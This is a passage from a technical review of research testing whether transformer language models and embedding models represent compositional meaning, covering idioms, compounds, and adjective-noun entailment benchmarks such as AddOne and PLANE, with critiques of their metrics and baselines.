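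The models did slightly better at telling an idiom from its matched phrase. Liu and Neubig used only pairs in which people had rated the idiom as less compositional, and counted how often the model's score was also lower for the idiom. This happened in 60% of pairs using RoBERTa's CLS token, 59% using GPT-2's last token and 46% using BERT's CLS token. Frequency and grammatical structure can't explain much of RoBERTa's success, so its vectors seem to reflect idiomatic meaning a little.

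All of these vectors came from the last layer and from phrases without a sentence, which puts BERT-type models at a disadvantage.

### Compounds in BERT

Studies that gave BERT whole sentences found much better agreement with people. *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* tested 628 English compounds written as one word. People had rated their transparency, which is how easily one can infer the meaning from the parts, on a scale from 1 to 7. "Handgun" got 6.29 and "cheapskate" 2.00. With L and R as the cosines between the compound's vector and those of its left and right parts, the predicted transparency is

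T = 1 + 6 · (L + R) / 2.

One study averaged each word's vectors over up to 100 Wikipedia sentences. Predictions from the best layer of the larger version of BERT then had a rank correlation of 0.476 with compositionality ratings, compared with 0.304 for fixed word vectors. When the compounds were given without a sentence, the same model's correlation was only about 0.2.

Part of the predicted transparency comes from how BERT splits words into tokens. It splits "snowboard" into "snow" and "board", for instance, but has a single token for some other compounds. Predicted transparency was higher for compounds with more tokens, as one would expect if a split compound's vector resembles those of its parts simply because the compound shares tokens with them.

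The researchers also reversed the compounds, turning "wartime" into "timewar", to test whether BERT represents how the parts are related. They used BERT's vectors to predict which part dominates the meaning of the original compound. Reversal reduced the correlation with human judgements from 0.39 to 0.11. They take this as a sign that BERT represents the relation between the parts and doesn't rely on shortcuts. That conclusion is too strong, because reversal would also change the prediction if the compound's vector were just an unequally weighted sum of its parts, which contains no information about how war is related to time.

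In *Semantics of Multiword Expressions in Transformer-Based Models*, Miletić and Schulte im Walde (2024) review research on multiword expressions and conclude that transformers capture their meaning inconsistently. For English compounds, a 2021 study found a correlation of 0.37 between BERT's predictions and human ratings of compositionality, while their own 2023 study reached 0.71. The 2021 study used the last four layers. The 2023 study got its best results from early layers, by comparing the compound's vector with the vectors of the words around it. The highest correlations for BERT come from compounds written as two words.

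It makes sense that this comparison works, because the text around "gravy train" is usually about money and a vector that still reflects gravy and trains will fit it badly. But the method can then identify idioms even if BERT does not represent what they mean, and it may work best in early layers because the vectors there are still close to the separate words. The 0.71 is therefore good evidence that BERT's vectors can help a tester find idioms, but weak evidence that they represent the idioms' meanings. An older method that learned one fixed vector for each whole compound had already reached 0.73.

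Results also depend on the language. Miletić, Schmid and Schulte im Walde (2025), in *Probing BERT for German Compound Semantics*, tested a German BERT on 868 compounds. The early layers again did best, but the correlations were clearly lower than in English. They suggest this is because German speakers form new compounds more freely, which makes the parts more ambiguous.

### Replacing an idiom with a synonym

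A more direct way to test whether a vector represents an idiom's meaning is to compare it with the vector of a synonym. He and colleagues replaced each compound in its sentence in several ways. "Eager beaver", for example, became "hard worker", which means the same, and "restless rodent", which replaces each word with a near-synonym but loses the idiomatic meaning. They then computed

A = cos(phrase, true synonym) − cos(phrase, word-by-word replacement).

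A should fall as compositionality rises. It should be clearly positive for an idiom and close to zero for a compositional compound, since both replacements preserve the compound's meaning, as with "wedding day" and "marriage date".

A rose with the compositionality ratings of English compounds, with rank correlations of 0.57 for BERT, 0.17 for Llama 2 and 0.58 for word2vec's fixed vectors. A was close to zero on average in every model, and lowest for idioms. So "eager beaver" was not reliably closer to "hard worker" than to "restless rodent", although idioms should be the easiest cases for a model that represents them correctly.

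These comparisons use only the vectors of the phrases themselves, because comparing whole sentences hid the differences. The English sentences were about 23 words long and shared over 91% of their words after a replacement, so even a random replacement left the sentence vectors very similar. To correct for this kind of inflated similarity, He and colleagues rescale each cosine s using the average cosine s₀ for random replacements:

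S = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The correction rescales cosine similarity so that the average for random replacements becomes 0 and a cosine of 1 stays at 1. If that average is 0.80, a cosine of 0.90 becomes 0.5. After this correction, Llama 2 did about as well as fixed word vectors.

Part of the pattern could arise because idioms may be harder to paraphrase than compositional phrases. "Hard worker" lacks the mild mockery of "eager beaver", while "financial assistance" means almost the same as "economic aid". Synonyms of compositional compounds also often reuse one of the words, as "research facility" does for "research lab", which could explain another part, but the pattern remained when the researchers removed such cases. Some of the word-by-word replacements are poor, which if anything strengthens the result, since a bad replacement should be easier for a model to reject.

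### Newer embedding models

Wold, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Idiomaticity in Text Embedding Models with 𝜀-compositionality*, used the same English compounds to test more recent models. Their method starts from a consequence of the principle of compositionality, which is that replacing a word with a perfect synonym can't change the meaning of the whole. Perfect synonyms hardly exist, so they measure how a small difference between two words carries over to the sentences that contain them. For words a and b, and a distance d of one minus the cosine,

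ε = d(sentence with a, sentence with b) / d(a, b) − 1.

Suppose that "black" and "dark" are 0.20 apart, and that changing "black box" to "dark box" moves the sentence's vector by 0.03. Then ε = 0.03/0.20 − 1 = −0.85. ε is this low mostly because the rest of the sentence stays the same. The researchers therefore compare the result with a baseline in which neither phrase is the original, such as "dark box" and "dim box". If the vector represents "black box" as a unit with its own meaning, changing it should have a larger effect than changing "dark box".

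The table shows how often ε was larger than the baseline, weighted by the size of the difference. A value of 50% means no difference. UAE, E5 and Qwen3 are embedding models, and the Qwen3 version is small, with 600 million parameters. For the first three models, the sentence vector is an average over tokens.

| Model | Compositional | Partly compositional | Idiomatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 49.1 | 58.9 | 52.7 |
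| ModernBERT | 46.7 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 80.8 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| Sentence-BERT | 34.6 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| UAE | 44.4 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| E5 | 42.0 | 60.8 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 78.8 |

Wold and colleagues conclude that most of the models distinguish idioms from compositional phrases. They consider E5 and UAE closest to human judgement, because only these two are clearly below 50% for compositional compounds and clearly above it for the others. By the same standard, ModernBERT and Sentence-BERT treat everything as compositional, and DeBERTa and Qwen3 treat nothing as compositional.

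The 50% line may deserve less weight because "black box" is an established phrase and "dim box" isn't, so a model could be reacting to familiarity rather than idiomatic meaning, as Wold and colleagues partly acknowledge. Compositional compounds like "winter solstice" are also established, so the rise from the first column to the last is better evidence. The rise is 28 points for E5, 17 for UAE and Qwen3, 14 for Sentence-BERT and DeBERTa, and only 4 for BERT, while ModernBERT falls by 2. Matching the three groups in frequency, as in CHIP, would make these differences more convincing.

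This result is compatible with the failures that He and colleagues found, because a model can pass the newer test by giving "black box" an unusual vector without placing it near "flight recorder". He and colleagues didn't test E5, UAE or Qwen3, so it's unclear whether these models place idioms close to their true synonyms.

### Idioms translated word for word

Translation can be used to test how models handle idioms without comparing vectors. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, had transformers translate 37,000 English sentences into seven European languages. The sentences contained 1,482 expressions such as "kick the bucket", used either figuratively or literally. A program labelled a translation as word for word if it contained a literal translation of at least one of the expression's key words, usually a noun.

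The models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative uses word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal uses. That gap should have been much larger, although the figurative range overstates the number of mistakes, because some idioms exist in both languages and a literal translation is then correct. The program also mislabelled some translations. When speakers of each language checked a sample of the figurative uses it had labelled as word for word, they agreed with 74% to 97% of the labels. The translation models are small and date from 2020, so these results are weak evidence of how well today's large language models translate idioms.

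Dankers and colleagues also found that when the models paraphrased an idiom, its tokens attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence, as if the models were processing the idiom as one unit. To test whether these internal differences affected the translation, they trained linear classifiers to predict from the idiom's vectors whether the model would paraphrase it, then removed the information that the classifiers used. This turned between 27% and 40% of the paraphrases into word-for-word translations. The Dutch version of "we don't see eye to eye", for example, changed from a normal way of saying that people disagree to a meaningless phrase about eyes.

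However, removing information about word frequency had almost as large an effect, at 27% to 34%. The experiment shows that idiomatic translations are easy to disrupt, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a specific signal for figurative meaning.

### Too little composition or too much?

Yu and Ettinger criticize transformers for composing too little, because their vectors hardly reflect how "law" and "school" combine, while the criticism in the idiom studies is that they compose too much. Both criticisms can apply to the same phrase vectors, as a sum of fixed word vectors shows. The sum contains only word content, so it fails both tests. It gives "law school" and "school law" the same vector, and it places "eager beaver" near "restless rodent" because "eager" is similar to "restless" and "beaver" to "rodent". He and colleagues found much the same pattern in BERT as in word2vec, so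 reliance on word content may well explain both failures in BERT too. If so, "too compositional" is a misleading description, because a vector can stay close to the separate words without combining their meanings at all.

The translation models, by contrast, can fairly be called "too compositional". A grammatical word-for-word translation of "kick the bucket" gets right who kicked what, so the model has combined the words properly. But, as a learner of English might, it has failed to recognise that the phrase has a conventional meaning.

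This may not always be a fault. Wold and colleagues note that people sometimes alter idioms, as in "it's raining tigers and wolves", and that a model that still processes the separate words may understand such variants better. Dankers and colleagues worry more that training translation models to be more compositional will make them translate idioms worse. Anyone who trains a model to separate "law school" from "school law" should therefore also check how well it handles idioms, and CHIP's matched pairs would be suitable for this.

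The difference between the correlations of 0.19 on CHIP and 0.71 on two-word compounds is harder to explain, because the studies used different phrases and layers, differed in whether they put the phrase in a sentence, and compared the phrase's vector with different things. The compounds probably also come from the kind of dataset in which frequency is a clue to compositionality. Running the 2023 method on CHIP's phrases, placed in sentences, would help separate these explanations. If the correlation stayed near 0.7, the low scores on CHIP would mostly reflect how Liu and Neubig measured compositionality. If it fell sharply, frequency or the choice of phrases would more likely explain the 0.71.

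## Testing composition through what a phrase entails

People who understand a phrase also know what it entails, meaning what follows from it. They know that a red car is a red vehicle, that a small elephant is not a small animal, and that an alleged thief may not be a thief. A tester can ask a model about such inferences without first choosing a vector to represent the phrase.

A model cannot answer some of these questions from word overlap alone. "A red car is a red vehicle" and "a small elephant is a small animal" have the same form and repeat the same share of words, but only the first is true. A model could still get both right by knowing one fact about "red" and one about "small", without combining either adjective with its noun. A test of composition therefore needs cases in which the answer for the same adjective depends on the noun.

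### Kinds of adjectives

Linguists sort adjectives by comparing what an adjective-noun phrase applies to with what its noun applies to. Let N, A and AN be the sets of things that the noun, the adjective and the whole phrase apply to.

| Kind of adjective | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intersective | AN is the overlap of A and N | red car |
| Subsective | AN is part of N, but there is no fixed set A | small elephant |
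| Privative | AN and N have no members in common | fake gun |
| Plain non-subsective | AN may or may not fall inside N | alleged thief |

An example adapted from *Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models* (Carvalho, Manino and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference between the first two kinds. A Canadian writer who is also an arsonist is a Canadian arsonist. But a skilled writer who is also an arsonist is not necessarily a skilled arsonist, because "skilled" means something different for each noun.

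Many adjectives don't stay in one class. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, point out that a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill, while a fake watch is usually still a watch. A fake crowd may count as a crowd if it consists of paid actors, but less so if it consists of painted dummies. These cases are the most useful for testing composition because the adjective alone doesn't determine the answer.

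### AddOne: inserting an adjective

*Most babies are little and most problems are huge* (Pavlick and Callison-Burch, 2016) introduced AddOne, a test in which a system sees a sentence and the same sentence with one adjective inserted, and must decide whether the first entails the second. For example, "The attack killed 12 civilians" entails "The deadly attack killed 12 civilians." Usually the adjective adds new information, so the answer is no.

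Whether people infer an added adjective can depend heavily on the noun. They readily infer that someone who has a baby has a little baby, but not that someone who has control has little control. Three people rated each sentence pair from 1 (definite contradiction) to 5 (definite entailment), and the test set contains 387 pairs with fairly clear ratings.

| Method | Accuracy on AddOne |
|---|---|
| Always answer "not entailed" | 85% |
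| Best system tested in 2016 | 87% |
| Give each adjective its most common answer in the training data | 92% |
| Agreement between people | 93% |

The best system scored two points higher than giving the same answer every time, which is within the margin of error for 387 pairs. Pavlick and Callison-Burch take the results to suggest that these systems couldn't even learn the usual effect of each adjective.

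A high score on AddOne is weak evidence that a model combines adjectives with nouns. The list in the third row gives each adjective a single answer, regardless of the noun or the rest of the sentence, yet it comes within a point of human agreement. Only about 30 of the 387 pairs have a different answer from the adjective's usual one, and some of those differences may be noise in the ratings. Accuracy on those pairs would be more informative, but there are too few of them to give a reliable figure.

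### PLANE: three questions about each phrase

*Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment* (Bertolini, Weeds and Weir, 2022) introduces PLANE, a much larger test with about 1.9 million items. It contains three kinds of question about adjective-noun phrases, and the answers follow by rule from the adjective's class. The third class, intensional adjectives, includes "fake", "former" and "alleged".

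| Question | Intersective: red car | Subsective: small elephant | Intensional: fake gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the noun apply? | car: yes | elephant: yes | gun: no |
| Does a broader noun apply? | vehicle: yes | animal: yes | weapon: no |
| Does the adjective apply with the broader noun? | red vehicle: yes | small animal: no | fake weapon: yes |

The first test had BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of both fill in a blank. For "small elephant", a prompt could state that a small elephant is a good example of an elephant and a poor example of a small animal. The model then had to fill in whether a small elephant is a "good" or "poor" example of an animal.

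The average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 70 to 99 for intersective adjectives, 20 to 48 for subsective ones and 45 to 62 for intensional ones. They also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. Bertolini and colleagues found that when both solved examples had the same answer, the models tended to repeat it. This explains much of the pattern in the scores. All three answers for "red" are yes, so repeating the answer is always correct. For "small", the first two answers are yes and the third is no, so repeating the answer gets the third question wrong.

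That third question is also the one that tests what the model has learned about the adjective. If the prompt gives the phrase as an example of both the noun and the broader noun, the adjective could be like "red" or like "small", and the model must have learned which. In all other cases, it could work out the answer from the two examples and the table above.

Training on other entailment data didn't help reliably. Two versions of RoBERTa trained on sentence pairs averaged 33 and 60 on PLANE, and one trained on AddOne averaged 31. BERT did much better after training on PLANE itself, reaching 85% accuracy on test items whose adjectives and nouns were all absent from the training data. It still reached 86% when the data contained only the third kind of question.

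BERT's performance may partly reflect how its tokenizer splits words. In this data, the tokenizer split many intersective adjectives into pieces but hardly any subsective ones, so an unsplit adjective was more likely to be subsective. Bertolini and colleagues conclude that word pieces helped BERT, but doubt that relying on them is a sound model of how composition works in language.

The rule that supplies the answers is a bigger weakness. It marks "a small mouse is a small animal" as false, because the inference depends on knowing that mice are small. It also counts every former president as a former politician, although some former presidents stay in politics. Ross and colleagues think the task may be ill-defined, since an adjective such as "fake" supports different inferences with different nouns. A model that answers such items as people do would lose points.

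The rule depends only on the adjective's class and the kind of question, so the noun never changes the answer. A model could therefore score 100% on PLANE with a list of adjectives and their classes.

### Prompts and probes on the same models

Dhar and colleagues tested four families of language models on AddOne and PLANE, using a basic, an instruction-tuned (marked "it" below) and a larger version from each family. They obtained answers in two ways, by having the model choose an option and by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers, and averaged the results.

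They also made a dataset, COMPCOMB, with 45 sets of three words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". The model has to pick which of the two longer words is closer in meaning to "coat". Here the answer is "trenchcoat", because a turncoat is a traitor.

The AddOne and PLANE scores are weighted F1, and the COMPCOMB scores are accuracy in percent.

| Model | AddOne | PLANE | COMPCOMB |
|---|---|---|---|
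| LLaMA 2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA 2 7B-it | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B-it | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B-it | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
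| Gemma 2 2B-it | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

To examine the internal vectors, Dhar and colleagues trained a linear probe on every fifth layer to predict the right answer for AddOne and PLANE. For COMPCOMB, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". The results were above chance in all models and, for AddOne and PLANE, usually best in the middle layers. They conclude that the models reliably represent composed meaning but often fail to use it in their answers.

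### Some models may be giving one answer throughout

A score of 33.33 appears five times in the PLANE column, and 78.49 appears three times in the AddOne column. Different models rarely get identical scores by accident, and a model that gives the same answer to every question would get exactly these scores.

Weighted F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two answers, weighted by how often each is correct. Suppose that a model always gives one answer, and that this answer is correct for a share p of the questions. Its precision for that answer is p and its recall is 1, so the F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The F1 for the answer it never gives is 0. The weighted score is then

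F = p · 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p).

Bertolini and colleagues made the two answers equally common in their own training and test splits, so p = 0.5 and F = 0.5/1.5 = 0.3333.

On AddOne, "not entailed" is correct for about 85% of the pairs. If it is correct for 330 of the 387 test pairs, p = 0.8527 and F = 0.7849. With 329 or 331 pairs, the score would be 78.13 or 78.86. (The paper by Dhar and colleagues gives the size of the test set as 510, which in the original dataset is the size of the development set. No whole number of pairs out of 510 gives 78.49.)

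So these models very likely gave the same answer to every question, though this is an inference from the scores, and only the individual answers could confirm it. CodeLlama 7B and the base Gemma 2 2B have the score that suggests this on both datasets. The other PLANE scores are hardly better. None of the twelve models scores above 43, while random guessing would score about 50.

A model that answered "entailed" at random nine times out of ten would score about 19 on AddOne. LLaMA 2's fall from 78 to 18 after instruction tuning may therefore reflect a switch from nearly always answering "not entailed" to nearly always answering "entailed". It doesn't show that the model was better at composition before tuning.

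The low scores may also come from a mismatch between prompts and labels. Dhar and colleagues describe AddOne as a test of removing an adjective, in which "the runner set a new record" entails "the runner set a record". The original test inserts the adjective instead. If they wrote their prompts to match their description but kept the original labels, a model that correctly predicted entailment would be marked wrong on most pairs, and the most accurate models would score lowest.

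The COMPCOMB results are also largely inconclusive. With only 45 sets of words, the margin of error is about 15 points for scores near 50%, so most of the differences between models could be chance. CodeLlama 7B has the highest score here, which is odd because it apparently gave the same answer every time on the other two datasets. If the right option usually came first in the prompt, always choosing the first option would also produce a high score.

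The probes' results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Dhar and colleagues compared them with a random baseline. On AddOne, guessing at random scores about 57 and always predicting "not entailed" scores 78.49, so a probe can score far above the random baseline without distinguishing entailed from non-entailed cases. A probe would have to beat the adjective list's 92% accuracy to suggest that the vectors combine the adjective with the noun.

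A linear probe could also do well on PLANE using separate facts about the adjective and the question. For example, it could add a score for the adjective's class to a score for the kind of question, and output yes if the total is above zero. With scores of 10, 0 and −10 for intersective, subsective and intensional adjectives, and 1, 1 and −1 for the three kinds of question, it would get eight of the nine combinations right, failing only on questions such as whether a fake gun is a fake weapon. Any probe that adds up separate facts must miss at least one combination, so near-perfect accuracy for all three classes would be evidence that the model had combined the facts, but above-chance accuracy would not.

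The comparison between probes and prompts is also uneven, because the probes learned from thousands of labelled examples (AddOne has 4,481 for training and PLANE has 60,012). The models may well encode an adjective's class without having learned what the questions in PLANE require. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

All twelve models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. Two of the four families specialize in code. Their scores are a poor guide to what the much more capable models of late 2026 can do.

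### Do vectors reflect the kind of adjective?

Carvalho and colleagues tested embedding models on 44,652 phrases made from 122 adjectives and 12 nouns. They based three tests on the assumption that if one set contains another, the corresponding vectors should be close together.

The first test checks whether a phrase's vector is closer to each of its words than the words are to each other. This should hold for "Canadian writer", because a Canadian writer is both Canadian and a writer, but not in general for "skilled writer". On phrases with one adjective, three of the six transformers passed every time, and the others showed no clear difference between the kinds of adjective. The researchers conclude that the models tend to treat all adjectives as intersective, like "Canadian".

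But any model that adds word vectors will pass. If the vectors a and n have length 1 and their cosine is c, then

cos(a + n, a) = √((1 + c)/2),

which is never smaller than c. For c = 0.3 it is 0.81. Carvalho and colleagues recognise that averaging guarantees a pass. "Treats all adjectives as intersective" may then just mean that the phrase vector lies between its two word vectors, which says nothing about whether the model takes a fake gun to be a gun.

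The second test compares pairs of phrases. The vectors for "Canadian writer" and "Canadian surgeon" should be closer together than those for "skilful writer" and "skilful surgeon", because a writer and a surgeon are Canadian in the same way but skilful in different ways. The third test checks whether the phrase's vector is closer to the adjective's than to the noun's. The researchers expect this mainly for adjectives like "fake" and "alleged", where the thing described may not belong to the noun's set. The table gives the share of cases in which each condition held.

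| Model | Second test | Third test: Canadian | Third test: skilful | Third test: alleged | Third test: fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| LaBSE | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Specter | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| OpenAI (small) | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Stella | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
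| GloVe | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| word2vec | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Stella does best among the transformers on the second test, but averaging word2vec's fixed word vectors does just as well. An average can pass this test because of the length of the adjective's vector. If the vectors for two nouns and an adjective are all at right angles, and the nouns' vectors have length 1 and the adjective's has length L, then the cosine between the two phrases is L²/(1 + L²), which is 0.5 for L = 1 and 0.8 for L = 2. So phrases with "Canadian" could be closer together than phrases with "skilful" just because "Canadian" has a longer vector.

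For the third test, Carvalho and colleagues write that no model scores highest for a non-subsective kind, but in their own figures three of the older models do. DPR and Specter score highest for "fake" and LaBSE for "alleged". The differences are small but in the expected direction. The three newer models are close to the adjective for nearly every kind.

Failing the third test may not be a fault. Someone who searches for "fake gun" presumably wants results about guns, not about fake paintings, so a good embedding model may need to keep the phrase close to the noun.

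*Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) extends this work to other modifiers. It allows a separate function for each kind of modifier, so "red" and "fake" don't have to follow the same formula. It calls a model ε-compositional for a kind of modifier if that kind's function always predicts the phrase's vector to within a distance ε. But as with reconstruction error, a small ε means little unless the tester limits which functions are allowed.

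Goodale and Mascarenhas's *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings* examines the adjective's vector instead of the whole phrase's. It compares sentences that differ only in the noun, such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon" and "Robert is a skilled carpenter". If a model represents the two as skilled in different ways, the vector for "skilled" should change more between the two sentences than the vector for "French" would.

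In BERT, RoBERTa and a sentence-embedding model, adjectives like "French" varied least across nouns, followed by "tall", then "skilled", with "alleged" varying most. When the researchers changed the person's name instead of the noun, the differences between kinds of adjective disappeared. The comparison is well controlled, but the kinds of adjective may also differ in other ways. "Good" and "bad" are common words with many uses, so their vectors might depend more on any neighbouring noun than those of much more specific words like "Nigerian" and "diabetic".

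They then trained two linear probes to predict the adjective's final vector. One received only the adjective's starting vector, and the other also received the noun's. The table shows how much adding the noun's vector raised the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

| Model | French | tall | skilled | alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-embedding model | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
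| BERT base | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| BERT large | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| RoBERTa large | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

The first three rows show the expected pattern, but the effect is very small in BERT. RoBERTa's vectors are so similar that both probes reach about 0.98, so the noun can help only slightly.

Goodale and Mascarenhas repeated the test with invented nouns to check that the models weren't just recalling familiar phrases. They trained a generator to produce new starting vectors that resemble those of real nouns. The noun still slightly improved predictions for "skilled" and "alleged" in the sentence-embedding model (by 0.016 and 0.022), but worsened them for every kind of adjective in BERT and RoBERTa. With invented nouns, BERT's vectors still varied more for "skilled" than for "French", so the noun did affect them, but not in a way that a linear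 probe trained on real nouns could predict.

A related prediction failed. Some linguists think that "gun" takes on a wider meaning in "fake gun", so that it can include things that aren't guns. If so, nouns should vary more after adjectives like "fake" than after "French" or "skilled". There was little difference in BERT large, and in the sentence-embedding model nouns varied most after intersective adjectives like "French".

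These findings don't really conflict with those of Carvalho and colleagues. A model can adjust the vector for "skilled" to fit "surgeon" while its single vector for "skilled surgeon" still lies between the vectors of the two words. The adjective's vector is the better place to look for this adjustment, and the evidence from it is fairly good for the sentence-embedding model and weak for BERT.

### New phrases and larger models

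Ross and colleagues tested larger models on phrases whose entailments depend on the noun as well as the adjective. They used 798 phrases, made from 102 nouns and 12 adjectives, six of them typically privative and six typically subsective. People had rated the phrases by answering questions like "Is a fake crowd a crowd?" on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The researchers found no instance of 180 of the phrases in C4, a large collection of web text, so the models had probably never seen those 180.

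For 28 of the phrases, linguists had also written short descriptions that point to one answer or the other. With these descriptions, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral answered about as well as people, and they did as well on new phrases as on common ones. However, only six of the 28 phrases were new, which gives 12 questions. The descriptions also supply part of the interpretation. A model that reads about a row of mannequins has to know what counts as a crowd, but it doesn't have to work out what "fake crowd" might mean.

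Without a description, there is often no single right answer, so the researchers first counted a model's rating as correct if it was within one standard deviation of the average human rating. The best models were correct on up to 95% of the phrases. But as with AddOne, knowing only the adjective was almost enough to do as well. A rule that answered "definitely yes" for the subsective adjectives and "unsure" for the privative ones came close, and only Llama 3 70B beat it.

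They therefore compared the probabilities each model gave to the five answers with the share of people who chose each one. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

| Model | Privative | Subsective | All phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
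| Mixtral | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 70B has the best total, and Ross and colleagues consider its answers reasonably human-like for 75% of the phrases. But its lead comes from the subsective adjectives, for which the answer is nearly always "definitely yes". For the privative adjectives, where the noun matters most, giving every answer the same probability fits the human ratings better than Llama 3 70B does.

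This doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstands "fake watch". People disagree a lot about these phrases, and the measure penalizes a model for overconfidence. A model could correctly rate a fake watch as closer to being a watch than a fake dollar bill is to being a dollar bill, and still score badly. A more informative test would correlate the model's average ratings with the human averages across nouns, separately for each adjective. A list that rates phrases by their adjective alone would fail this test, because it gives every phrase with "fake" the same rating.

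The models also had trouble when an ordinary adjective had an unusual effect. People doubt that a homemade cat is a cat, but Llama 3 70B was confident that it is. When the researchers had it write 12 short stories about a homemade cat and answer the question for each one, many of the stories were about knitted or cardboard cats, and the divergence between its answers and people's fell from 1.00 to 0.33. So the model could work out what the phrase probably refers to, but its immediate answer didn't reflect this. Overall, though, the method reduced the share of phrases with a human-like match from 75% to 61%.

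Phrase frequency had no detectable effect on how well Llama 3 70B matched the human ratings. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on memorised phrases, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answers. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes the view that people understand new phrases by analogy with ones they know. A model might similarly reason that a fake handbag is a handbag because a fake watch is a watch. Ross and colleagues tested a simple analogy method that averaged the human ratings of similar phrases, and the larger models did better than this method. But the method used fixed word vectors to find similar phrases, and a more refined kind of analogy might do as well as the models.

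Older models did worse with other constructions. Ross and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024, including Coil and Shwartz's *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile*, as evidence that models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2 don't generalize well to new noun compounds. They also cite a 2022 study in which BERT and GPT-3 couldn't handle phrases with several adjectives, such as "my favorite new movie", which need not be my favorite movie overall.

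The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published results on any of these tests. The 798 phrases would be a good place to start, since they already have human ratings and the noun often changes the answer. But those ratings have been public since 2024 and may be in newer models' training data, so a tester should also add new phrases and collect ratings for them.
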